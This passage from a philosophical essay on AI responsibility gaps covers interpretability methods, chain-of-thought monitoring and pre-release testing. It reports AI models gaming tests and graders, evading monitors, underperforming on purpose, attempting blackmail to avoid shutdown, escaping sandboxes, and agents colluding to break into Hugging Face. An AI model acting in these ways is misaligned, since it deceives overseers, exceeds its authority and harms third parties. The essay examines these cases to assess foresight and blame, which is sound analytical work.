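The arithmetic is correct, but the second requirement does not match how we blame people. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. The man foresaw a one-in-six chance of this, so by these rules he could bear at most a sixth of the responsibility. Nobody else can bear the rest, so the rules imply a responsibility gap even though no AI is involved. We would say the man is fully to blame, because a one-in-six chance of killing somebody was more than enough reason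 not to pull the trigger.

The fourth requirement treats blame as a fixed total to be divided. But if two people together push a third off a cliff, each can be fully to blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga appeal to joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole harm. Two full shares would add up to 2, though, which the requirement rules out. The requirement also leaves no room for accidents that are nobody's fault, like the loss of Matthias's Mars vehicle.

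Another problem is that AI agents count as members of the loop, so they can bear responsibility, which Matthias denied. In the hospital example, the loop consists of a doctor and two programs, and Λ is 0.175. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that full allocation is possible. But the doctor's share cannot exceed 0.825, so if programs cannot be blamed, the rules leave a gap here as well. The company that built the programs and the hospital that bought them are outside the loop and can receive no share, although blame most likely belongs with their earlier decisions.

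The limit of 1 − Λ on foresight is also doubtful, because someone may be unable to predict any of an agent's actions and still be nearly certain of the result. For example, a trading firm may know that its agents will lose money on some day this year without being able to predict a single trade.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, which they say checks only whether the model is internally consistent. They also show that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome, as they think some African and Confucian traditions would allow. They have proved that four particular rules conflict, and a reader can respond by giving up one of them.

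### Finite machines and the cost of checking

The undecidability theorems apply to programs with unlimited time and memory, or to models that can produce texts of any length. Real systems have limited time and memory, and their outputs have limited length. Amer and colleagues accept that if a model's outputs have a maximum length, an exact filter always exists, because the forbidden outputs form a finite list. But no general method can produce the right list for every maximum length.

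Even the halting problem is decidable for a computer with fixed memory and no outside input. A memory of 300 bits can be in at most 2³⁰⁰ states, so a program that runs for more steps than that must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever without halting. Running a program for that long is impractical, because 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a computer doing a billion billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 4 × 10³⁵.

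Completely predicting a real network's behavior by trying every case is possible in principle but infeasible in practice, though shortcuts may still work. Engineers, for example, calculate the heaviest load a bridge can bear instead of driving every possible combination of vehicles across it.

A defender of premise 2 can reply that sometimes there is no shortcut. Amer and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Ball, Gluch and colleagues, who showed, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, that an efficient filter need not exist even where an exact one does. For example, a user might hide a harmful request inside a puzzle that takes a minute of computing to solve. The model has a minute, so it solves the puzzle and answers, but a filter that has to respond in a tenth of a second cannot distinguish this puzzle from a harmless one.

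The company could give the filter as much computing power as the model, check the reply as well, or refuse puzzles that the filter cannot solve. Each option raises costs or makes the model less useful, so the result is a serious reason to think cheap, perfect filtering is infeasible. However, it applies to attackers who disguise what they want, and a tenant asking about her deadline has no reason to do that.

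Another version of the reply is that running a system may be the only way to find out what it will do. Stephen Wolfram called this computational irreducibility. Some calculations have a shortcut, such as adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result. For others, such as the halving and tripling rule, nobody knows a general method much better than doing the steps. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly claim that a harm checker would have to simulate the program it checks.

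We can answer many questions about a program without running it. If it has no access to a network, for example, we know that it won't send an email. Where irreducibility does hold, nobody can learn the answer with less work than a full run, but the developer can still run the program before anyone relies on the result, as when the charity checks each reply before the tenant sees it. Turing wrote that machines often surprised him largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect. That is a poor excuse for a company that could have run the program.

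Irreducibility is a better excuse when the outcome depends on how the world responds to the system. A firm can test its trading agents on last year's prices, but it can't find out how other traders will react to them next week, because that test would need a copy of the market.

### Ordinary software

Turing's and Rice's theorems apply to spreadsheets, tax software and lift controllers as much as to neural networks. In 1987 Fred Cohen published a proof that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is a virus. Companies still sell virus scanners, and we would blame a company whose scanner missed a virus that all its competitors' scanners detected.

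In an earlier version of their paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) compare superintelligence with ordinary software. People run billions of programs without a formal guarantee that they are safe. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, yet we are confident that it won't. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt we could be as confident about a superintelligence, partly because it is harder to make assumptions about machines that learn, but they say computability theory cannot settle the question.

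Some ordinary programs come with much stronger guarantees. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved that it does what its specification requires. Rice's theorem did not prevent this, because they only had to prove something about one program, which they designed with the proof in mind. Nobody designs the individual parameters of a deep network, so there is much less to base a proof on. If the makers of deep networks have an excuse that other developers lack, it comes from this difference and not from undecidability, which applies to other software too.

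## Whether interpretability can restore foresight

Nobody designs the parameters of a deep network, but researchers can study them after training. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. If it succeeded, developers could foresee failures that now surprise them, and opacity would be a valid excuse for far fewer people.

### What an explanation would have to deliver

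To restore foresight, interpretability has to let developers predict a network's behaviour before it causes harm. The predictions have to cover untried inputs, because a developer who has tried an input has already seen the output. They also have to cover most of the behaviour that could do serious harm, and be practical for a developer to produce.

An explanation found after the harm helps with accountability rather than with foresight of that harm. Suppose an engineer discovers, after a tenant has lost her home, that the housing chatbot confuses two kinds of eviction notice. The company can now give her an honest account of what went wrong, much as Coeckelbergh's judge owes the offender an answer. The discovery came too late to warn her, but the company can now foresee that the chatbot will give wrong dates to other tenants with the same kind of notice.

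A tool can matter without predicting every failure. If it reliably predicts one kind, opacity stops being an excuse for that kind.

### Sparse autoencoders

Because of superposition, each neuron's value mixes several features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes the values of a layer's neurons, gives each feature on a long list a strength of zero or more, and tries to rebuild the original values from those strengths. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

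error in the rebuilt values + λ × sum of the strengths,

where λ is a number that sets how heavily training penalises the use of many features at once.

The two-neuron network described earlier shows why the penalty is necessary. When the input is a bicycle, its neurons have the values −0.5 and 0.87. An autoencoder with three features can rebuild these values exactly by giving "bicycle" a strength of 1. It can also rebuild them with bicycle at 2, dog at 1 and umbrella at 1, because equal amounts of the three patterns cancel out. The strengths add up to 1 in the correct description and 4 in the misleading one, so the penalty is smaller for the correct one.

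Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature strongly and give it a label, or have a language model do so. It is harder to establish whether the labels are good. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applied the usual quality scores to networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing, and in many settings found scores similar to those for trained networks. A high score therefore doesn't show that the features reveal what a network has learned. The blogger agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, blames the automatic labelling, which may improve as models write more specific descriptions.

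*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* reports a more practical test by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They tested whether autoencoder features help to detect harmful intent in users' messages that differ from the training examples, using new jailbreaks as the unfamiliar messages. They compared the autoencoders with linear probes, which multiply each neuron's value by a weight and add up the results, with weights fitted to examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The autoencoders did worse than the probes, which worked very well and needed little compute, and the team cut back its basic research on autoencoders.

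*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. Autoencoders sometimes beat simple methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

These tests do not settle whether autoencoders can fulfil their main promise. A probe can detect only what somebody has thought of and labelled, whereas an autoencoder might reveal a feature that nobody was looking for. That would help with the failures that best support premise 2. But *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* also notes that features that seem interpretable often fail to activate on examples where they should. A developer who saw that the "eviction law" feature was inactive could not rule out that the chatbot was drawing on eviction law.

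### Circuit tracing

A list of active features doesn't explain how they lead to an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, followed features from prompt to output in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a more readable substitute for part of the network. The substitute has 30 million features and imitates what that part does to its inputs.
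2. Run a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the next token.
3. Discard the weak links and group related features by hand, which leaves a diagram of the main steps.
4. Test the diagram on the original model by suppressing or replacing features and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

For example, the model named Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model output "Sacramento". There was also a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route was only part of the mechanism.

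Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model did. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the companion paper on methods, the largest substitute model matched the original model's top choice of token on 50% of prompts. The researchers close the gap with correction terms that nobody can interpret. The method also takes as given which earlier words the network attends to, without explaining why.

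The correction terms make each diagram specific to one prompt. Researchers have to run the model on that prompt before they can draw the diagram, so the model's answer is already available. The diagrams therefore give foresight only when they reveal a mechanism that also operates on other prompts.

Interpretability findings sometimes let developers foresee failures. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model they studied declines by default to answer questions about people, and that features for familiar names switch this default off. In one case, the model apparently gave a false answer because an author's name was familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model could not correctly name one of that author's papers. A developer who knows this can predict that the model will tend to make things up about moderately well-known people, and can test such names before release.

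In another example, other researchers had trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the software that scores replies during training, such as its higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and to conceal that it was doing so. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one when they kept the same words and removed the conversational layout. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability that the model would add an unwanted rhyme to a poem from about 48% to 12%. Someone who noticed the feature before release would have had reason to expect odd behaviour, even without seeing any. However, the researchers already knew about the hidden goal, and much of the model's habit of recommending chocolate came through a separate route that did not involve these features.

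The method is also slow. A trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a diagram. The careful developer who asks the housing chatbot 20,000 questions would need about 30,000 hours, or 15 years of full-time work, to trace them all, and might learn something useful from 5,000 of them. Researchers at several organisations have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that it would very probably miss computations that matter for safety.

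### Words a model is ready to say

In 2026 Anthropic's researchers published a much cheaper method. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, translate a network's internal values into a ranked list of words that those values make the model more likely to use, now or later. They calculate how a small change in the values at one layer would change the values at the final layer, and average this over 1,000 prompts:

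J = average of (change in final values ÷ change in values at this layer).

They call the tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of slopes. Take a layer with only two values, which stand at 2 and 1. Suppose that raising the first value by 1 raises the score of "spider" by 3 and that of "ant" by 0.5 on average, while raising the second by 1 lowers "spider" by 1 and raises "ant" by 2. Then

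spider = 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and ant = 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 3,

so "spider" ranks higher.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the internal pattern for "spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When they swapped that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

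The tool can also reveal things that a model does not write. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary requests for code, words such as "fake" and "secretly" ranked high at the start of its reply, while a normal version of the model showed almost none. They also tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so in 180 trials, but words such as "fictional" appeared in its internal values. After the researchers removed the patterns for these words, it attempted blackmail 13 times. By the rule of thumb given earlier, 180 trials without blackmail put the rate below about 1.7%, whereas the altered model's rate was 7%. Removing the patterns may have changed other things too, so 7% isn't an estimate for real use.

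This comes closer to foresight than circuit tracing does, because a developer can inspect a model on harmless prompts and find a warning of harmful behaviour on others. The computation is also manageable, since the developer builds one table per layer, once for each model, and reading it takes a single multiplication. *J-Space*, a post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, but most of the evidence still comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

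The patterns the tool reads account for less than 10% of the variation in the network's internal values. They seem to matter a great deal for reasoning in several steps, but other tasks bypass them. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The tool might likewise miss a harmful habit that training has made routine.

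The lens also identifies only concepts that fit in a single token, does not show how they are related, and sometimes returns words that make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring with it is sufficient.

Honest mistakes are a further difficulty. If the housing chatbot has learned the wrong deadline, the lens may show "fourteen" and "days" as clearly as it would for the right one. The tool can help detect deception because a deceptive model may represent the fact that it is deceiving, but a model that is simply wrong has no such signal, so someone still has to compare its answer with the law.

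### Reading the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone with access can read it without special tools, and software can monitor it at scale. If an agent writes that it will delete a file to hide an error, the monitor can stop it before it acts. This would give foresight of a particular action, which most other methods cannot provide.

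Reading a model's written reasoning can restore foresight only if the text reflects what actually produces the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which a user suggested an answer to a hard calculation. The model wrote down steps that looked like an ordinary calculation leading to this answer, but it had worked backwards from the suggestion and invented an intermediate number to fit.

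A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the internal word patterns described above and gave the model mathematics problems. Its performance fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately, which suggests that it relied partly on the written steps. A plan would be harder to conceal if the model had to write it down to carry it out.

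OpenAI's latest results suggest that monitoring a model's chain of thought is becoming less effective. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's report of a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, compared with earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded monitors while carrying out sabotage.

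These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide. The company found no sign that Astra conceals messages in ordinary-looking text, so the risk may be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may behave better, but a model that reveals less would also receive fewer flags from a monitor that relies on its reasoning.

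Developers influence how readable a model's reasoning is. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, allowing more computation between one written word and the next. The experts Fortune interviewed did not necessarily think this had made Astra harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would take the design further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard.

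According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called reading the chain of thought valuable but "fragile". A company that knows this and still chooses a less readable design has helped cause its own ignorance, like the bank with the unreadable credit-scoring program.

### Whether opacity will pass

Some researchers think opacity is temporary. Lindsey and colleagues compare their tools to the microscope, which first let biologists see cells, and believe that work on the tools' known limitations can close the remaining gap in understanding. Progress since then gives them some support. In 2025 a specialist needed an hour or more to trace one prompt through a model, and a year later a developer could get a partial reading of every prompt almost for free. Anyone who holds a network's parameters can inspect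 every part of it, so there is no barrier in principle like those that secrecy or undecidability would create.

The opposing argument is that an explanation short enough for people to read has to leave things out, and that it will leave out rare failures. Lindsey and colleagues report that only an overwhelmingly large diagram seems able to describe the model's mechanisms faithfully, so they simplify. Training a sparse autoencoder has a similar effect. If the autoencoder has room for one more feature, a feature that is active once in 1,000 tokens will reduce the average error about 1,000 times as much as an equally strong one that is active once in a million. Training will therefore tend to choose the common feature, even if the rare one leads to disaster.

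Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has also lowered his aims. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he describes how his team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to work it can check against specific safety goals on today's models.

A complete, readable account of a large model is probably infeasible, given the strong argument from omission and Søgaard's point about a million simple rules. But a developer doesn't need one to foresee a particular kind of failure. The probe that detects harmful intent captures little else about the network, just as a doctor can diagnose diabetes from a blood test without understanding the whole body. Researchers can also train interpretability tools on rare and dangerous examples instead of ordinary text, which reduces the bias towards common features.

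This answer covers only dangers that somebody can name. For the rest, developers depend on tools that find features nobody was looking for, and these tools have had the weakest results so far. Developers therefore cannot yet foresee most serious failures by examining a network's internals. It is too early to tell whether this will become feasible, partly because network designs keep changing.

### What a new tool does to blame

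Each tool that makes a failure discoverable raises the standard for what a careful developer should have known. How far it raises that standard depends on whether the tool works, what it costs and who can use it.

The DeepMind team was disappointed that autoencoders did not beat probes, but the same experiment showed that probes, a simple method that needs little compute, can recognise harmful intent from a model's internal values. If a developer uses no such check and a preventable misuse follows, the developer will find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen it. The case for blaming a developer who never traced circuits is much weaker, because circuit tracing is slow and fails on most prompts.

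The housing charity can't look inside a chatbot it only rents, so progress in interpretability mainly raises the standard for developers. That progress also makes it reasonable for the charity to ask the developer, before signing a contract, which checks it ran and what it found.

An inspection that finds nothing excuses a developer less than it may seem to. Suppose that 100 in every 1,000 models have a dangerous hidden tendency, and that a tool finds 30% of them and never raises a false alarm. It will detect 30 models and pass 970, of which 70 are dangerous. Passing therefore lowers the probability that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 7%. If the tool found 95% of the dangerous models, the probability would fall to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that their own method could justify only a very modest increase in confidence when it finds nothing. A developer that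 relies on such a result to release a dangerous model has a better excuse than one that never looked, but only if it knew and allowed for how much the tool misses.

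## Whether testing before release can restore foresight

Opacity does not excuse a failure that testing before release would have revealed, but such testing misses some kinds of failure. In July 2026, a test itself caused harm when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers.

### What testers measure

A capability test measures the most a model can do. Testers give the model many attempts and often switch off its safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. A test of tendencies measures what a model does when it could cause harm but nobody has asked it to. For example, testers may tell an agent to tidy a company's files and check whether it deletes records that its instructions protect. They often use simulated tasks, such as a copy of an office network with invented staff, so that mistakes do no real harm.

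The housing charity could test its chatbot in both ways. A capability test would check whether the chatbot can work out the right deadline from a complete eviction notice. A test of tendencies would leave out a necessary detail, such as the day the notice arrived, and check whether the chatbot asks for it or guesses.

Developers run many of these tests themselves and invite outsiders, such as the UK AI Security Institute, to run others. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders then assesses the model's abilities and safeguards and advises the company's leadership.

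A developer may also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear power stations and oil rigs. A safety case for a model that might attack computer networks could rest on any of these claims:

| Claim | Evidence for it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unable to carry out the attack. | Capability tests with safeguards off | Users may later find a technique that gets more out of the model. |
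| The safeguards would stop the attack. | Experts try to get past them | Real attackers may have more time. |
| The model does not attack anyone unless told to. | Tests of tendencies | The model may behave differently in a test. |

Once a model passes the capability test, the developer can no longer claim that it lacks the ability and has to rely on the other claims, which are harder to support with good evidence.

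### Tests that run out

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures ability by a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. The calculation fits a curve to the model's results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b],

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

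To find h, testers need tasks that the model often fails. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and said that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If a test set has only five tasks longer than that, a model that completes 55% of such tasks would still complete all five about one time in 20. Completing all five therefore shows that the horizon is probably longer than 16 hours, but not whether it is a day or a month.

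Cheating makes the results even harder to interpret. Suppose that, of ten tasks of the same length, a model solves four properly, cheats on two and fails four. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 50% if the testers exclude the two tasks. The time horizon would be longer than these tasks under the first rule, shorter under the second and equal to them under the third. METR faced this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It published three estimates that depended on how it scored cheating, and did not consider them robust.

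### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better when its situation resembles a test. Suppose an agent breaks rules in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of test tasks as tests and never breaks a rule in those. The testers will measure a rate of 1%. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong figure.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that writing this made it less likely to break rules. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

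Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In the experiment described in the previous section, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail only after researchers removed internal patterns for words such as "fictional".

Developers can reduce the problem by making tests more like real use, for instance by replaying real sessions, and by releasing a model to a few people and watching closely. These methods may still miss some failures, but a developer that relies only on obvious tests has a weak claim that it could not have known more.

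### Failures that OpenAI caught

OpenAI has twice stopped using or releasing a model because of what it observed. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI could prevent this kind of failure by foreseeing it, without knowing which user's task the model would overstep in. A model's ability to recognise tests also matters less when the result is bad, because if models behave better in tests than in use, one that oversteps in a test is even more likely to overstep elsewhere.

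OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the other model, which can work alone for very long periods and had passed the company's tests. OpenAI first gave it to a limited number of staff. In one task it was told to post its results only to an internal messaging service. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and posted the results on a public website. The existing tests had not captured such behaviour, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it.

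OpenAI then replayed some of the sessions that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. But one of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on the machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI also notes that a replayed session may go differently because of randomness, so a replay without the failure does not prove that the safeguards would have stopped the original one.

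OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". A developer that accepts this can't treat a model's success on its tests as proof that the model is safe, and has reason to keep watching the model after testing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks. In each task an agent must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products, so that OpenAI could measure their full ability.

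Some agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers using accidentally published passwords and previously unknown flaws. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. About 95% of those involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

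The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report. The "package server" is an internal service that supplied the agents with software.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a note for other agents on the package server. | Investigators reconstructed this later. |
| Late May | Agents used the server to reach the internet, which the rules forbade. | One team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. |
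| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator access to the server. | An alert led staff to the test and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the server. | Staff discovered the administrator access and took the server offline. |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the known gap and resumed cybersecurity tests. | The leaders of the response did not realise that the message board existed or what it meant. |
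| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and started new message boards. | OpenAI did not detect the activity until 19 July. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | OpenAI still had not detected it. |
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in. | OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. |

OpenAI had probably also learned about the long-running model's escape by early July, since it restored access several weeks before it described the incident on 20 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

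Even the agents' motive surprised OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) first wrote that they had broken in to get the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected a scoring program to check whether they had used the intended method, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that program. OpenAI's version of the program did not check the method, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

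The agents therefore knew they were being tested, and this knowledge made them behave worse. The result also reveals a flaw in the test, since its scores could have counted cheating as hacking skill.

### Which premise each surprise supports

Opacity explains little of why OpenAI did not know about the attack, because the agents wrote down what they were doing. Some wrote that the attack was outside their task and then joined it. OpenAI had software that monitors such reasoning but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from this incident.

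The quantity of text was a bigger obstacle than the unreadable parameters. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They warn that these agents made errors and may have described the behaviour too charitably. At least 96 transcripts also contained records the agents had falsified, although all the cases the researchers found were small experiments.

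The cooperation between agents was emergent in Bertina and Shakeri's sense, because it arose from training without anyone deciding on it. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool and believes they extended this habit to other channels. During the attack, agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent probably could not have, however long it worked. Testing one agent at a time would not have shown this. But OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in parallel, all able to reach the same package server, and its staff had seen the message board in May and June, so only the scale of the cooperation remained surprising.

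OpenAI blames distribution shift for part of the behaviour. It says the message board took the models outside their training conditions, and that they did not reliably distrust messages from unknown agents. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead after another agent posted permission and a six-minute deadline.

Impossible tasks also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be attacked in the intended way. Before July, OpenAI could have counted its unsolved tasks and either removed them or given agents a way to report broken tasks.

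The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. When OpenAI later repeated the tasks with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring for customers but does not excuse the test, because OpenAI had chosen to remove those protections.

Random sampling made it impossible to say which agent would start the trouble, but the number of agents made it likely that one would. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would try to contact others in this way. Among 20,000 agents, the probability that at least one does so is

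1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 0.86.

The agent that started the main message board did not know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier, so the idea was evidently not a fluke. Behaviour varied between copies of the same model, and some agents refused in writing to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack.

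### What OpenAI could have controlled

A safety case for the test itself would have had very little to support it. OpenAI had chosen capable models, so it could not claim that they were unable to attack. It had removed the safeguards that block dangerous requests, and it had seen other agents escape their restrictions. The case would have had to rest on the sandbox, which OpenAI says it had tested and validated. But on 5 July its staff discovered that agents had already taken control of the package server. They closed the gap they knew about, and agents found another within about a day of the tests restarting. The sandbox would hold only if the models failed to find flaws in it, and the test was meant to measure how well they could exploit flaws.

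Staff could have stopped the test on 27 June. After 5 July they could have kept the tests paused until they understood what the agents had been doing, or restarted with the monitoring software switched on. They could also have removed the agents' access to the package server. OpenAI did this on 20 July, within a day of the alert, and at first blocked all outgoing network connections as well. Better control was therefore feasible, although the agents needed the server to install software and OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter controls slowed its research.

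OpenAI accepted responsibility in general terms, writing that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in its response to early warnings had contributed. The technical report says that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the accompanying post says they "should" have, which is closer to admitting fault. Neither document names anyone who made a wrong decision. Hugging Face's systems also had flaws, and some of its users had exposed their own passwords, but neither the company nor those users had agreed to take part in a test.

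### Anthropic's failed tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests since April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes one case, in which an agent running Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the agent used passwords obtained this way to enter a security company's systems.

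People had set up Anthropic's tests wrongly, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find flaws in software that was supposed to contain them. Anthropic's failure therefore gives less support to the idea that deep networks prevent foresight, because a careful check of the set-up might have prevented it. OpenAI could not have learned from Anthropic's incidents before its own, since Anthropic disclosed them afterwards. But two leading developers assumed that their tests were isolated from the outside world, and both turned out to be wrong within a few months.

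### Unforeseeable or unforeseen

OpenAI has some reason to call the attack unforeseeable. It describes the event as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation, and as an "outlier scenario" that required several unlikely events to coincide. The agents used flaws unknown to the software's makers. The warnings also look clearer in hindsight than they did to staff who had to interpret them one at a time. An engineer who saw agents leaving notes for each other in May could hardly have concluded that 700 of them would attack another company in July.

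That argument works for this particular incident, because it was infeasible to predict which agents would break into Hugging Face, on which day and through which flaws. It works much less well for the general kind of failure, because by 5 July OpenAI's staff had seen agents communicate without permission, reach the internet and seize control of an internal server.

In May, agents in training had already used other people's exposed passwords on Hugging Face, although it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI noticed at the time. Researchers had also known for years that models cheat on tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* cites METR's 2025 finding that telling models not to cheat had almost no effect.

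The evidence therefore suggests that the failure was foreseeable, although it was not foreseen. Premise 2 requires that everyone involved lacked foresight and control, however careful they were, but OpenAI as a company had enough information to keep the tests paused. It is harder to say this of any one employee, because the team that saw the message board in May, the staff who answered the alert in June and the leaders who restarted the tests in July each seem to have known only part of that information. This is the problem of many hands, and as with the housing charity and its developer, the remedy was to share information.

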